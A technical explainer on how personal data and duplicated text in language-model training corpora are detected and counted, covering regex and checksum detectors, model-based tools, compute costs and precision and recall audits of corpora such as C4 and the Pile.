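# Personal data and duplicated text in language-model training corpora: detection, scoring and the limits of scores

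## What a corpus scan counts, and why

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the public web, so it includes news and recipes, but also phone numbers, voter lists and huge numbers of copies of the same login notice. A corpus scan is a program that counts some of this material, usually strings that point to a person, such as email addresses, and text that occurs more than once. Builders, buyers and regulators rely on the counts when they decide whether a corpus is fit to use, what it is worth, or what its documentation should disclose.

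### From web page to corpus

Building a corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many builders skip this step and start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Extraction software then strips out menus, scripts and formatting code to leave the readable text, but it never removes them completely. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports a good deal of leftover web code among the most repeated strings in ten corpora. The most frequent duplicate in one corpus, OSCAR, was a website's registration prompt, with 1.8 million copies.

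Next, builders filter the text. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) describes how the builders of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and removed pages that had obscene words, placeholder text or fewer than five sentences. None of these filters is designed to detect personal data. Finally, many builders mix sources. The Pile, another widely used corpus, combines 22 smaller datasets, including medical papers, patents and film subtitles. Its makers deliberately included some sources more than once to give them extra weight, which is largely why more than 60% of its documents are duplicates.

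A document is whatever the corpus builder stored as one record, such as a web page, a code file or a book. Its length is measured in tokens, the pieces into which software called a tokeniser cuts text before a model reads it, often words or parts of words. Documents vary widely in length. In the Pile, 7,533 documents contain only whitespace, and one, an encyclopedia, has 28 million tokens. Token counts also depend on the tokeniser. Subramani and colleagues report 383 billion tokens for the Pile's 210,607,728 documents, while Elazar and colleagues, using a different tokeniser, report 286 billion for the same documents. Matches that occur at a rate of 100 per million tokens on the first count therefore occur at 134 per million on the second.

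Corpus builders scan their data before training. The team behind Dolma used the tools of Elazar and colleagues while assembling the corpus, and found bugs in its own software for removing duplicates. Sellers and buyers also have reasons to scan, now that some developers pay for text. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* mentions OpenAI's agreement with the discussion site Reddit. Outside auditors scan whatever corpora are public. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) documents personal information in CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Regulators want to know whether a developer had a legal ground for collecting the data. Nearly all the published counts concern open corpora such as C4 and the Pile, because the largest developers keep their training data private.

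### Six terms on one page

An invented page from a small rowing club's website reads: "Thursday's junior session is off. Questions to Ilse Brandt, 020 7946 0018. Our treasurer is back at her desk after a hip operation."

The phone number is an *identifier*, a string that can single out a person or a device. The sentence about the treasurer contains no identifier, but it is still *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, because the club has one treasurer and anybody in town can find out who she is. A *detector* is a pattern, rule set or model that marks likely personal data. A detector built for phone numbers will produce one match on this page and miss the more intimate fact about the treasurer.

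Suppose the crawler saves the page twice, once from the club's own site and once from a mirror. The copies match character for character, so they are *duplicates*. The secretary then changes Thursday to Tuesday and posts the notice again. The new version is a *near-duplicate*, a text almost the same as another, with a similarity above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the scan.

*Memorisation* is a property of the model. If somebody types "Questions to Ilse Brandt," and a model that trained on the page continues with 020 7946 0018, the model has retained that piece of the page. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, use a strict test. They give the model the words that precede an identifier in the original document, have it pick the most likely token at each step, and count verbatim repetition only if the model produces the whole identifier.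 Looser definitions also accept near-verbatim text.

*Test-set contamination* occurs when a training corpus contains material from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. If the club's coach, a maths teacher, posts twenty benchmark problems with answers on the club blog, a model that trains on the blog may later do well on the benchmark because it has already seen the answers.

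### Personal data in Europe, PII in America

The word "identifiable" makes the European definition of personal data wide. Under Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person is identifiable if someone can pick them out directly or indirectly, whether by a name, a number, location data or an online identifier, or by factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. Information about the treasurer's hip falls well within this definition. In *What is personal data?*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls the concept broad and recommends assessing unclear cases individually.

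Fully anonymised data fall outside the regulation. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone could still reverse the swap, remain personal data according to the Irish guidance. The EU's highest court has since held in *EDPS v SRB* that such data are not necessarily personal in all circumstances, as the National Law Review explains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed to keep the existing wording. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position.

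Americans more often use the term personally identifiable information, or PII. The official wording does not obviously make PII a narrower idea than personal data, though it is usually seen that way. One definition in *PII*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers names, social security numbers, biometric records and any other information "linked or linkable" to an individual, including medical and employment information. An archived federal page, *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, adds that the term is not tied to any single category of information and calls for case-by-case assessment, which seems similar to the Irish advice.

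The narrow definitions are mostly in the statutes. In *Reconciling Personal Information in the United States and European Union*, Schwartz and Solove (2013) found that American law has many inconsistent definitions, often written for one industry, which tend to cover only data already linked to an identified person. Much of US privacy law therefore leaves out data that could be linked to a person but haven't been, while European law protects them fully. Schwartz and Solove wrote before California and other states passed general privacy laws, so the gap has probably shrunk. Still, a US health privacy rule that binds hospitals and insurers would not apply to a rowing club's news page.

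Corpus research often defines "PII" more narrowly than either legal system does. Elazar and colleagues quote a broad federal definition that includes biometric records, but they count only phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). That is a sensible choice for a first survey of ten corpora, but the resulting figure covers only a small part of what European law treats as personal data.

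### A taxonomy by type and risk

In 2023, Subramani and colleagues sorted what they call personal information into six classes, drawing on definitions from the United States, the United Nations, the EU, Brazil, China and elsewhere.

| Class | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-centred | Characteristics true of a person at birth, mostly hard or impossible to change | Nationality, gender, caste |
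| Society-centred | Characteristics that develop during life and that many countries treat as a special status | Immunisation status |
| Social-based | Membership of a social group | Player on a women's softball team, student at a particular university |
| Character-based | Sequences of letters and digits that often single out one person or a few | Credit card number, bank account number, email address |
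| Records-based | Documents that are not generally available and allow identification | Health or financial records |
| Situation-based | Facts about a particular time or place that can pinpoint a situation | Date, time, GPS location |

A second scale grades risk by how few people the information fits and whether it reveals anything sensitive. Low-risk information applies only to a large group. Medium-risk information applies to a small group and isn't sensitive. Information is high risk if it uniquely identifies someone or reveals something sensitive about a small group, and extreme risk if it uniquely identifies someone and reveals something sensitive about them.

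By these definitions, Ilse Brandt's phone number is high risk and the treasurer's operation is extreme risk. The authors first describe character-based strings as high risk but later call the whole class extreme risk, which is hard to reconcile with their own scale when the string is only an email address.

For anyone building a scanner, the important distinction is between the character-based class and the other five. A program can recognise a character-based string by its format. An email address needs an @ sign, and the last digit of a credit card number has to satisfy a checksum. "Back at her desk after a hip operation" has no fixed format, and only someone who follows the surrounding words can tell that it concerns a real, findable person. The taxonomy has no collective name for the other five classes, but "context-based" describes them well enough.

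Subramani and colleagues list names among the character-based types they wanted to detect, but they could not write a workable pattern for them. They relied instead on Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with trained models, which marked 1.44 billion names in C4. Without names, Presidio's total for that corpus drops from 1.48 billion matches to 40 million. Two scans of the same corpus can therefore differ by a factor of 37 just because one counts names and the other doesn't.

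Information that is hard to detect can be just as dangerous. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that gender, birth date and postal code are together enough to identify 87% of people in the United States, though none of the three identifies a person on its own. Proximity matters for the same reason, since a stranger can learn more from a name next to a phone number than from either alone. In C4, almost 2.5% of Presidio's matches had a match of another type within 200 characters, usually a name beside something else. The share is small because names made up more than 97% of all matches, and many of them had no other type of match nearby.

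### Two inferences from a count

People who act on a scan generally rely on one of two inferences. The first is that identifiers in the text indicate privacy risk, so a corpus with more of them is more dangerous to the people it mentions. The second is that repetition indicates memorisation and contamination, because a model will retain text that is repeated many times in its training data, and a corpus with many duplicates probably contains some test questions too.

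A high match count can indicate real personal data, but it also includes false matches. When Subramani and colleagues read the 100 C4 documents with the most matches, 31 were dumps of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names, and another eight were American voter lists with home addresses. But 43 contained only book numbers, product codes, map coordinates and similar strings that the detectors had wrongly flagged. Models can reproduce the real identifiers. In the 2026 study by Subramani and colleagues, Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of 483 hand-checked identifiers exactly. A match count also doesn't measure harm, since a scan counts a plumber's advertised number the same as the number of somebody hiding from a violent partner. A low count is even harder to interpret, because the scan misses personal information that can be recognized only from context.

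The second inference combines two claims, one about memorisation and one about contamination, and the evidence for them differs. On memorisation, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy think tank, argues that verbatim recall is rare relative to the size of modern corpora and concentrated in highly duplicated text. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier research that links duplication to memorisation, as well as later, contrary findings on data with less web text. Contamination depends on overlap between the corpus and the benchmark, and a test question needs to appear in the corpus only once, so copies inside the corpus are weak evidence of it. In C4, for example, Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicate documents but did find questions from GLUE, a well-known set of language tests.

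Identifiers and copies are therefore proxies for harms that nobody has measured directly, and people chose them partly because they are easy to count and search for. Elazar and colleagues built sixteen analyses on counting and searching alone, and could process more than 35 terabytes of text on a single large machine. Tools that use trained models are slightly better than patterns at finding identifiers, according to the 2026 study by Subramani and colleagues, but they are far too slow for a whole corpus. The 2023 taxonomy paper gives two reasons for testing for character-based strings, which are that these put people most at risk and that a program can find them. Human readers would notice details such as the treasurer's hip operation, but C4 alone has 365 million documents, and Subramani and colleagues chose not to give even their sample of matches to hired annotators because that would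 have shown the private details to more strangers.

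## Finding email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers

A detector finds only the types of identifier it was built to find, and the types searched for in recent open corpora vary considerably. The Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text, was searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. For Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, the search left out phone numbers but included international bank account numbers (IBANs). *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) searched 154.56 billion tokens of German text, mostly old newspapers and books, for six types. *mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024), whose web corpus covers 163 languages, included passport numbers and used a separate program, TruffleHog, to look for API keys, the passwords that programs use with online services.

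| Corpus | Email | Phone | IP address | Payment card | IBAN | Other types | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None | Patterns |
| Apertus training data | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | None | Patterns, but not on maths or code |
| German Commons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Web addresses | Patterns and Presidio |
| mOSCAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Passport numbers, API keys | Patterns and TruffleHog |

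Everything in the table has a more or less fixed format. Names and street addresses are missing from all four lists. Phone numbers are also missing from the Apertus list, probably because its data cover more than 1,800 languages and countries write phone numbers in many different ways.

Searching for more types of identifier doesn't always improve detection. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues searched C4 for US social security numbers, which have nine digits and no checksum. Their pattern produced 5.3 million matches, but none in a hand-checked sample of 200 was a social security number. They suggest writing patterns for the types that matter in a given context, such as one country's phone numbers.

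### An email pattern, piece by piece

A regular expression, or regex, is a compact description of a set of strings. Software moves along the text and reports every stretch that fits the description. Futeral and colleagues print this one for email addresses:

`^[\w\.]+@[\w-]+\.[\w-]{2,4}$`

- `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the string, so nothing may come before or after the address.
- `[\w\.]+` stands for one or more characters, each of them a letter, digit, underscore or full stop. This is the username.
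- `@` stands for itself.
- `[\w-]+` stands for one or more letters, digits, underscores or hyphens, which make up the main part of the domain.
- `\.` stands for a full stop. Without the backslash, a full stop in a regex usually means "any character".
- `[\w-]{2,4}` stands for two to four more characters, such as "org".

The pattern matches ilse.brandt@example.org but misses ilse@example.co.uk and every other .co.uk address, because it allows only one full stop after the @ sign. It also misses addresses with endings of more than four letters, such as .museum, and addresses with a hyphen or a plus sign in the username.

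The start and end markers are harder to explain. If software applies the pattern to a whole paragraph, it finds an address only when the paragraph contains nothing else. The phone, card, IP and passport patterns for mOSCAR have the same markers. But an earlier cleaning step deleted every block of text with more than 30% digits or more than 20% capital letters, so no remaining block could match any of those four patterns as a whole. The builders must have tested smaller pieces, such as single words, or used patterns that differ from the printed ones.

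The WIMBD tools, from *What's In My Big Data?* by Elazar and colleagues, take the opposite approach and accept almost any run of characters on either side of an @ sign, up to a space or certain punctuation marks. They then discard matches whose domain has no full stop or whose username is only an opening bracket. This catches the .co.uk addresses, but also `remirror/ui@0.7.3`, the version label of a software package, and `65%@0.00262`, from a scientific paper.

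Subramani and colleagues published the regexes-and-rules detectors in 2026 as an improvement on WIMBD. Their email pattern is more exact and doesn't match the string from the scientific paper. As printed, though, it would still match the `ui@0.7.3` part of the package label, because it allows a domain made only of digits. Requiring a letter in the last part of the domain would fix that.

None of these patterns matches "ilse [at] example [dot] org", because it has no @ sign. People write their addresses this way to keep them out of automatically collected lists, so the scan misses the addresses of some people who tried hardest to avoid being found. A builder can convert the bracketed forms to ordinary punctuation before searching. Unbracketed "at" and "dot" are harder to handle because both words are common in English.

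### Rules for phone numbers

The WIMBD phone pattern looks for a space and then three digits, three digits and four digits, with optional brackets, hyphens or full stops between the groups. Any run of ten digits therefore fits, and the web is full of those. Its makers added two filters: a match must not contain a web address, and neither "ISBN", "DOI" nor "#" may appear within 50 characters of it. Subramani and colleagues go further. Their 2026 detector handles each candidate as follows:

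1. It rejects the match if another digit follows the tenth, since the string is then part of a longer number.
2. It looks at the 20 characters before the match for any of 22 warning terms, including "isbn", "patent", "serial", "tracking" and "receipt".
3. It checks that letters make up at least 10% of the text just before the match, up to 50 characters back. This removes map coordinates and tables of figures.
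4. It tests the area code and the next three digits, the central office code, against the numbering plan that the United States and Canada share.
5. It removes known placeholders, such as 1234567890 and the opening digits of pi.

Elazar and colleagues list some of the false matches their pattern produced. Checking four of them by hand against the newer rules shows what those rules add.

| Digits in the text | What they were | Result under the 2026 rules |
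|---|---|---|
| 4012138149625 | A product's barcode number | Rejected, because it has 13 digits |
| 1633812509 | A time, in seconds since 1970 | Rejected, because no area code starts with 1 |
| 3975217152 | A memory reading in a computer log | Rejected, because 397 is not an area code |
| 2083899728 | Output from a faulty program | Accepted, because 208 is the area code for Idaho |

The first-digit test is especially useful because it removes every Unix timestamp in seconds from September 2001 to May 2033. These all have ten digits and start with 1.

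Other numbers from program code fit the phone numbering plan. The largest value that a standard 32-bit signed integer can hold is 2147483647, and 214 is an area code in Dallas. While checking matches by hand, the 2026 team found that both its own detector and WIMBD could match this value as a phone number. The printed list of placeholders now includes it, but not 2147483648, which is one higher, also appears in code and passes all the same tests.

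Each rule can also remove real phone numbers. One of the warning terms is "pin", and the detector apparently matches these letters even inside longer words, since only one term on the list, " wo ", has spaces around it. If so, "For shipping call" is enough to make it discard the number that follows. The rule about letters drops most entries in a list of phone numbers without names, because they have only digits in front of them, although such a list may be exactly what an auditor hopes to find. The 2026 team checked whether the surviving matches were right but did not measure how many real numbers the rules had removed.

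WIMBD and the newer detector miss most phone numbers from other countries. For example, neither matches Ilse Brandt's London number, 020 7946 0018, which has eleven digits in groups of three, four and four. The mOSCAR pattern is meant to work for any country, and it matches her number. But it accepts any string of 5 to 24 digits with optional separators, so it also matches American postcodes and dates such as 2026-12-05. A corpus builder would do better to use a separate pattern and numbering plan for each country, chosen by the page's language or web domain.

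The passport pattern for mOSCAR is even looser. As printed, it matches any string of 6 to 15 capital letters or digits, including "UNESCO" and "WARNING". Passport numbers vary between countries and are hard to tell from other codes by the string alone, so the obvious fix is to require the word "passport" nearby.

IP addresses have a similar problem. The usual kind is four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by full stops, and many software versions and section numbers have the same form. WIMBD marked "version number 10.0.0.163" and section 8.6.2.2 of a programming standard as IP addresses. The 2026 detector adds a pattern for the newer, longer IP addresses, but its warning terms include neither "version" nor "section". That may be why it was clearly better than WIMBD on emails and phone numbers but not significantly better on IP addresses.

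### Checksums for cards and bank accounts

Payment card numbers and IBANs include a checksum, which is one or more digits that the issuer calculates from the rest of the number so that a typing error will usually show up. A detector can repeat the calculation and discard any string that fails.

Card numbers use the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. A number passes if all the digits then add up to a multiple of 10. In 5555 5555 5555 4444, a test number that payment companies publish for software developers, two of the 4s become 8s, and six of the 5s become 10 and then 1. These add up to 22. The untouched digits, two 4s and six 5s, add up to 38. The total is 60, so the number passes. If the final digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the detector would reject the number.

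The IBAN check moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on up to 35 for Z), and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. About one in 97 random strings of the right shape passes, compared with one in ten for card numbers.

In the 2023 comparison of simple patterns with Presidio on C4, the IBAN pattern had no checksum and produced 53,806 matches, of which 7.5% were correct in a hand-checked sample. Presidio, which applies the checksum, produced 4,777 matches, of which 98.5% were correct. These rates imply about 4,000 real IBANs from the simple pattern and 4,700 from Presidio, so the checksum seems to have removed most of the false matches and kept the real ones.

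The Luhn test helped much less with card numbers. Subramani and colleagues counted 344,771 card matches using patterns alone and 61,405 using Presidio, which applies the test, but only 2.5% of Presidio's matches were real. That implies roughly 1,500 real card numbers in all of C4. One in ten card-length product codes passes the test by chance, so when these codes are far more common than card numbers, the false matches outnumber the real ones.

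The mOSCAR card pattern checks the opening digits that identify Visa, Mastercard and other networks, but it has no checksum. It also doesn't allow for spaces, so it misses a card number typed in groups of four, as it appears on the card.

### Models that use the surrounding words

Patterns are of little use for finding names, because the same word can be a name in "Rose rang the treasurer" and a verb in "the river rose". Named-entity recognition is the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. People label many examples by hand, and a model learns from these examples which words are likely to be names in which contexts.

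Presidio uses a model of this kind for names. The quality of its matches varies a lot by type. Subramani and colleagues checked its name matches in C4 and found that about half were correct. The tool also tended to label a single colon as an IP address, which made it worse than a simple pattern at detecting IP addresses.

A more recent option is Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI (2026) released in April. OpenAI started with a small model that predicts the next token, replaced the final layer so that the model labels each token of an existing text, and changed the design so that it can use the words on both sides of that token. It detects eight types of information: names, postal addresses, emails, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

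For every token, the model calculates 33 scores. One is for "background", meaning nothing private. The other 32 cover the eight types in four positions each: the beginning, inside or end of a passage, or a passage of a single token. In "Questions to Ilse Brandt", if each word is one token, the correct labels are background, background, beginning of a name, end of a name. Choosing the best score for each token separately could produce an invalid sequence, such as a name that ends without having begun, so Viterbi decoding finds the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score. Users can adjust this step to mark more text, which also produces more false matches, or to mark less.

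On one large synthetic benchmark, the model found 98% of the tokens it should have marked. On a set of invented medical and legal questions, it found only 79.5%, and just 41.4% of what it marked was correct by the benchmark's labels. Part of the gap arises because the second benchmark counts only information about the person who asked the question. After further training on a tenth of that benchmark's training examples, both figures rose to about 96%. Web text differs from both tests, so a builder should check the model on a sample of the actual corpus, as OpenAI recommends.

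Another OpenAI test is more informative for corpus work. It used about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms: with a clue before the identifier ("This is my home landline number:"), with the clue after it, and with no clue. The table gives recall (the share of identifiers the model found) for four types of identifier.

| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
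| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Postal address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

The model needs little help from context to find emails and names, but it misses two out of three phone numbers when no clue precedes them. This is partly because OpenAI trained it to mark a number only if it is associated with a private person, and a bare number doesn't show whether it is. But web directories and leaked contact lists often look like the "no clue" examples, and a pattern for the right country's phone numbers would do better on them. Postal addresses are a stronger reason to use a model because they are so hard to describe with a pattern, yet the model found fewer than half of them even with a clue in front.

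In 85 examples that disguised identifiers with forms like [at] and [dot], the model found 97.6% of the identifiers, but nearly half of what it marked was wrong. Recall was lower for digits spelled out as words (67.4%) and for odd spacing (63.1%). It also varied by language, from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese in a set of synthetic texts in 13 other languages.

Identifiers are harder to detect when the clue to what they are is far away. In one test, a writer says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI thinks the training data had too few cases like this. The model's design may also contribute, because each of its eight layers can draw on only 128 tokens in either direction.

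None of the eight types covers health, so even a perfect version of this model would leave the treasurer's operation unmarked.

### The cost of a model at corpus scale

Tools like Presidio are too slow for some training corpora but not for others. The 2023 team ran Presidio over all of C4 and the Pile, and Gienapp and colleagues used it together with patterns on the German Commons. But Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the size of the German Commons, and speed is a more serious problem at that scale.

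Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 50 million of them for any one token, so it should take far less compute to run than its size suggests. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, which gives 100 million operations per token, or 10²⁰ for a trillion tokens. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a modest rate for current data-centre hardware, would need about 280 hours to process a trillion tokens. Processing 15 trillion would take about 4,200 hours on one chip, or less than two days on a hundred.

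Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the smaller Apertus, scanning the same text would therefore add roughly 0.2% to the computation. This estimate leaves out comparing tokens with one another, preparing the text and moving data, so the true figure could be several times higher. A developer who can pay for the training can pay for the scan, even at ten times the estimate. An outside auditor with a single chip would need about six months to run the scan.

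The documents also have to be processed in large batches. In OpenAI's demonstration, the model takes 65 milliseconds to label one seven-word sentence. At that speed, labeling C4's 365 million documents one at a time would take at least nine months.

### Choosing a method, or combining two

For emails, IP addresses and the phone numbers of known countries, patterns with rules are usually the right choice. They are fast, and anyone who runs the same code on the same text will get the same count, which matters when a buyer wants to compare two corpora. The rules should include a checksum test wherever the type has one. Some types aren't worth a pattern. US bank account numbers, for example, are just 8 to 17 digits, and only 0.5% of Presidio's matches for them in C4 were correct.

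A model is a better choice than pattern matching when names or addresses matter, when the text is informal and likely to be sensitive, such as forum posts or customer emails, or when the scan should leave out organisations. Elazar and colleagues point out that their patterns also count the phone numbers and email addresses of government offices.

Many builders could use both patterns and a model. In one design, a loose pattern first collects candidates from the entire corpus, and a model then classifies each one using the surrounding words. The 2026 regexes-and-rules detectors produced 25.6 million matches in the Pile. If the model is given 200 tokens around each match, it processes about 5 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the corpus. Builders can therefore use a much larger and better model than anyone would run over the full text. The second stage can't recover anything the first one missed,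 so the pattern should err toward matching too much.

OpenAI's work on its benchmark gives some idea of how well a large model can judge labels. The company used GPT-5.4 to review passages that either Privacy Filter or the benchmark had marked, but not both. Where only Privacy Filter had marked a passage, human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions that a label was missing and agreed with all of them. Agreement was 85% for passages that only the benchmark had marked. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a second stage, which mostly decides which existing marks to discard.

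Another combination runs a name model only on the text around each matched identifier. This will find many of the riskiest pairs, such as a phone number with its owner's name beside it, with a fraction of the computation a full scan needs. It misses people whose names appear with no identifier nearby.

Corpus builders can also vary the detection method by source. Subramani and colleagues suggest that rules for which detectors to run on each part of the Pile could greatly reduce false matches, but they have not tested this. The Apertus team similarly left maths and code unscanned because false matches were so common there. Skipping code can miss many real addresses, however. Elazar and colleagues estimate that The Stack, a large corpus of program code, contains 4.3 million real email addresses.

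The number of false matches a corpus builder can accept depends on how the matches will be used. TruffleHog marked about 200,000 possible API keys in mOSCAR. Futeral and colleagues checked 1,000 of them by hand and found two that might be real. They deleted all 200,000 blocks of text anyway, which was a small loss for a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Based on that sample, 200,000 would be about 500 times too high as an estimate of the number of leaked keys.

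## Measuring how often a detector is wrong

Any detector needs an audit before people rely on its counts, and the hand check that found mOSCAR's false API keys was a small one. *Precision* is the share of matches that are correct, and *recall* is the share of identifiers in the text that the detector finds. An auditor who knows both can estimate the number of identifiers present by multiplying the number of matches by precision and dividing by recall. Most published audits of training corpora measure only precision, because a labeller can do that by reading the matches, while measuring recall requires reading text that the detector did not flag.

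### From a labelled sample to an expected count

An audit of precision has four steps:

1. Divide the matches into strata, which are groups likely to have different error rates, such as web pages and academic papers.
2. Draw a random sample of matches from each stratum, and have someone label each match as right or wrong after reading the text around it.
3. Compute the precision in each stratum, then average these figures, weighting each stratum by its share of all the matches.
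4. Calculate a confidence interval, and multiply the estimate and both ends of the interval by the total number of matches.

Suppose a detector marks a million strings as email addresses, 900,000 on web pages and 100,000 in academic papers. An auditor labels 100 from each source and finds that 70 of the web matches and 96 of the academic ones are correct. Web pages supply nine-tenths of the matches but only half of the sample. Weighting each source's precision by its share of the matches gives 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 96%, or 72.6%, for an expected 726,000 real addresses. The unweighted precision of 83% would give 830,000, or 104,000 more.

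The standard error is the square root of the sum of w²p(1 − p)/n over the strata, where w is a stratum's share of the matches, p its precision and n its number of labels. Here it is 4.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 645,000 to 807,000 addresses. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the web pages. If the auditor had labelled 180 web matches and 20 academic ones, the interval would have extended about 6 points each way instead of 8.

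Subramani and colleagues audited the Pile in 2026 using five strata (academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous text). They labelled 1,750 matches in all, 250 of each type for each set of detectors, WIMBD's and their own. The table shows the results for their own detectors. The numbers of correct labels were calculated from percentages elsewhere in the paper.

| Type | Matches in the Pile | Correct out of 250 | Raw precision | Expected true count | Precision implied by that count |
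|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16.39 million | 214 | 86% | 12.62 million | 77% |
| IP address | 7.80 million | 127 | 51% | 4.41 million | 57% |
| US or Canadian phone number | 1.28 million | 61 | 24% | 0.28 million | 22% |
| The same with +1 in front | 0.17 million | 81 | 32% | 0.03 million | 17% |

The two precision columns most likely differ because of the weighting. If each stratum supplied about 50 of the 250 labels, a stratum with few email matches affected the raw figure as much as one with millions. Email matches were probably more accurate in the smaller strata, so weighting lowers the estimate from 86% to 77%. Weighting raises the estimate for IP addresses.

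The published counts have no confidence intervals. For a simple random sample of 250, the interval for emails would be about 72% to 82%, or 11.8 to 13.5 million addresses. For ordinary phone numbers it would be 17% to 27%, or roughly 213,000 to 344,000, which is much wider relative to the estimate. The true intervals are probably wider than these, since the totals may depend mostly on labels from one or two large strata.

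### The same detector on other corpora

Precision measured on one corpus is a poor predictor of precision on another. Elazar and colleagues labelled up to 100 matches of each type in each of their ten corpora. The table covers eight of these corpora and gives the sample size in brackets where it was below 100.

| Corpus | Email | Phone | IP address |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR (web pages) | 100% | 91% | 43% |
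| C4 (web pages) | 99% | 92% | 56% |
| RedPajama (mixed sources) | 100% | 94% | 30% (95) |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 43% | 65% | 48% |
| The Stack (program code) | 53% | 9% | 55% |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 94% (17) | 7% | 0% (16) |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 97% | 31% (13) | 0% (12) |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 100% (10) | 100% (1) | Reported as 0% (0) |

Adjusting for precision can reverse the ranking of two corpora. The Stack has 505 million phone matches and OSCAR has 118 million, but after the adjustment, The Stack has 45 million phone numbers and OSCAR has 107 million.

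Some of the estimates are based on one labelled match or none. The estimate of 1.47 million phone numbers in S2ORC depends on a single labelled match, which was correct. If only one match in twenty were real, a single draw would still be correct 5% of the time, so the true number could be as low as 73,000. The sample contained no matches for IP addresses in S2ORC, and the estimate is given as zero when "unknown" would have been better, since the full scan produced 373,095 matches.

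For the Pile, the two audits roughly agree on IP addresses (4.1 million and 4.4 million) and are within a factor of two on emails. For phone numbers, they differ by a factor of 137: Elazar and colleagues estimate 38 million, and Subramani and colleagues 0.28 million. The newer rules may well discard real numbers, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the 2026 team also labelled WIMBD's phone matches and found almost none correct, whereas the WIMBD team had found 65% correct. One possible reason is that the WIMBD team drew its 100 matches from random documents without stratifying, so a few long contact lists could have supplied many of them. The two teams may also have had different standards for accepting a ten-digit string as a phone number. Anyone who needs this figure should label a new sample, with a written rule for doubtful cases.

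### Estimating what a detector missed

Neither audit measured recall, so the number of email addresses in the Pile can only be estimated within a wide range. The detector's 12.62 million correct matches would mean the corpus contains about 14 million real addresses if it found 90% of them, or about 21 million if it found 60%.

Measuring recall requires labellers to read many documents because identifiers are rare in ordinary text. Elazar and colleagues' estimates for C4 imply one email address per 48 documents and one IP address per 458. To find 200 of each without a detector, labellers would have to read nearly 10,000 documents for the email addresses and about 90,000 for the IP addresses.

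It is more practical to label a smaller collection completely, preferably one with plenty of personal data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) does this for 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Nine people searched the pages for eleven types of sensitive information and found some on 15,956 of them. Larson and Leach then ran four detection tools on 1,773 labelled documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with social security numbers, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. For seven of the eleven types, none of the tools had a detector, so recall was zero.

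Human labels have errors too. For *StarCoder* (2023), a project to train a model on program code, paid workers labelled about 12,000 files. When the project checked 300 files, it found that the workers had identified 99% of email addresses but only 85% of IP addresses and 74% of usernames. The choice of files can also distort recall. More than half came from a search with existing detectors, including email and IP patterns. This was a sensible way to collect rare types, but files in which a pattern has already found something make that pattern's recall look better than it is. An auditor can avoid this by computing recall on only the randomly chosen files, or by weighting the two groups.

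Recall estimates, like precision estimates, are uncertain when they are based on few examples. The earlier *SantaCoder* (2023) benchmark had 400 labelled files but only 34 secret keys. The detector found slightly more than half of the keys, and the margin of error on that recall estimate is about 17 percentage points either way.

With seeding, the auditor avoids the search by inserting invented identifiers into documents, running the detector and counting how many it finds. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports a test with 900 known values in 100 documents, in which a pattern-based detector found 800, or 88.9%. It found every value of eight types but missed all 100 referee names. If each document had included a second referee, adding one name that the detector misses and one phone number that it finds, its score would have dropped to about 82%. Overall recall therefore depends on the mix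 of types the auditor chose. The detector also found the name of each document's main subject only because it had that name in advance, which is impossible in a web crawl.

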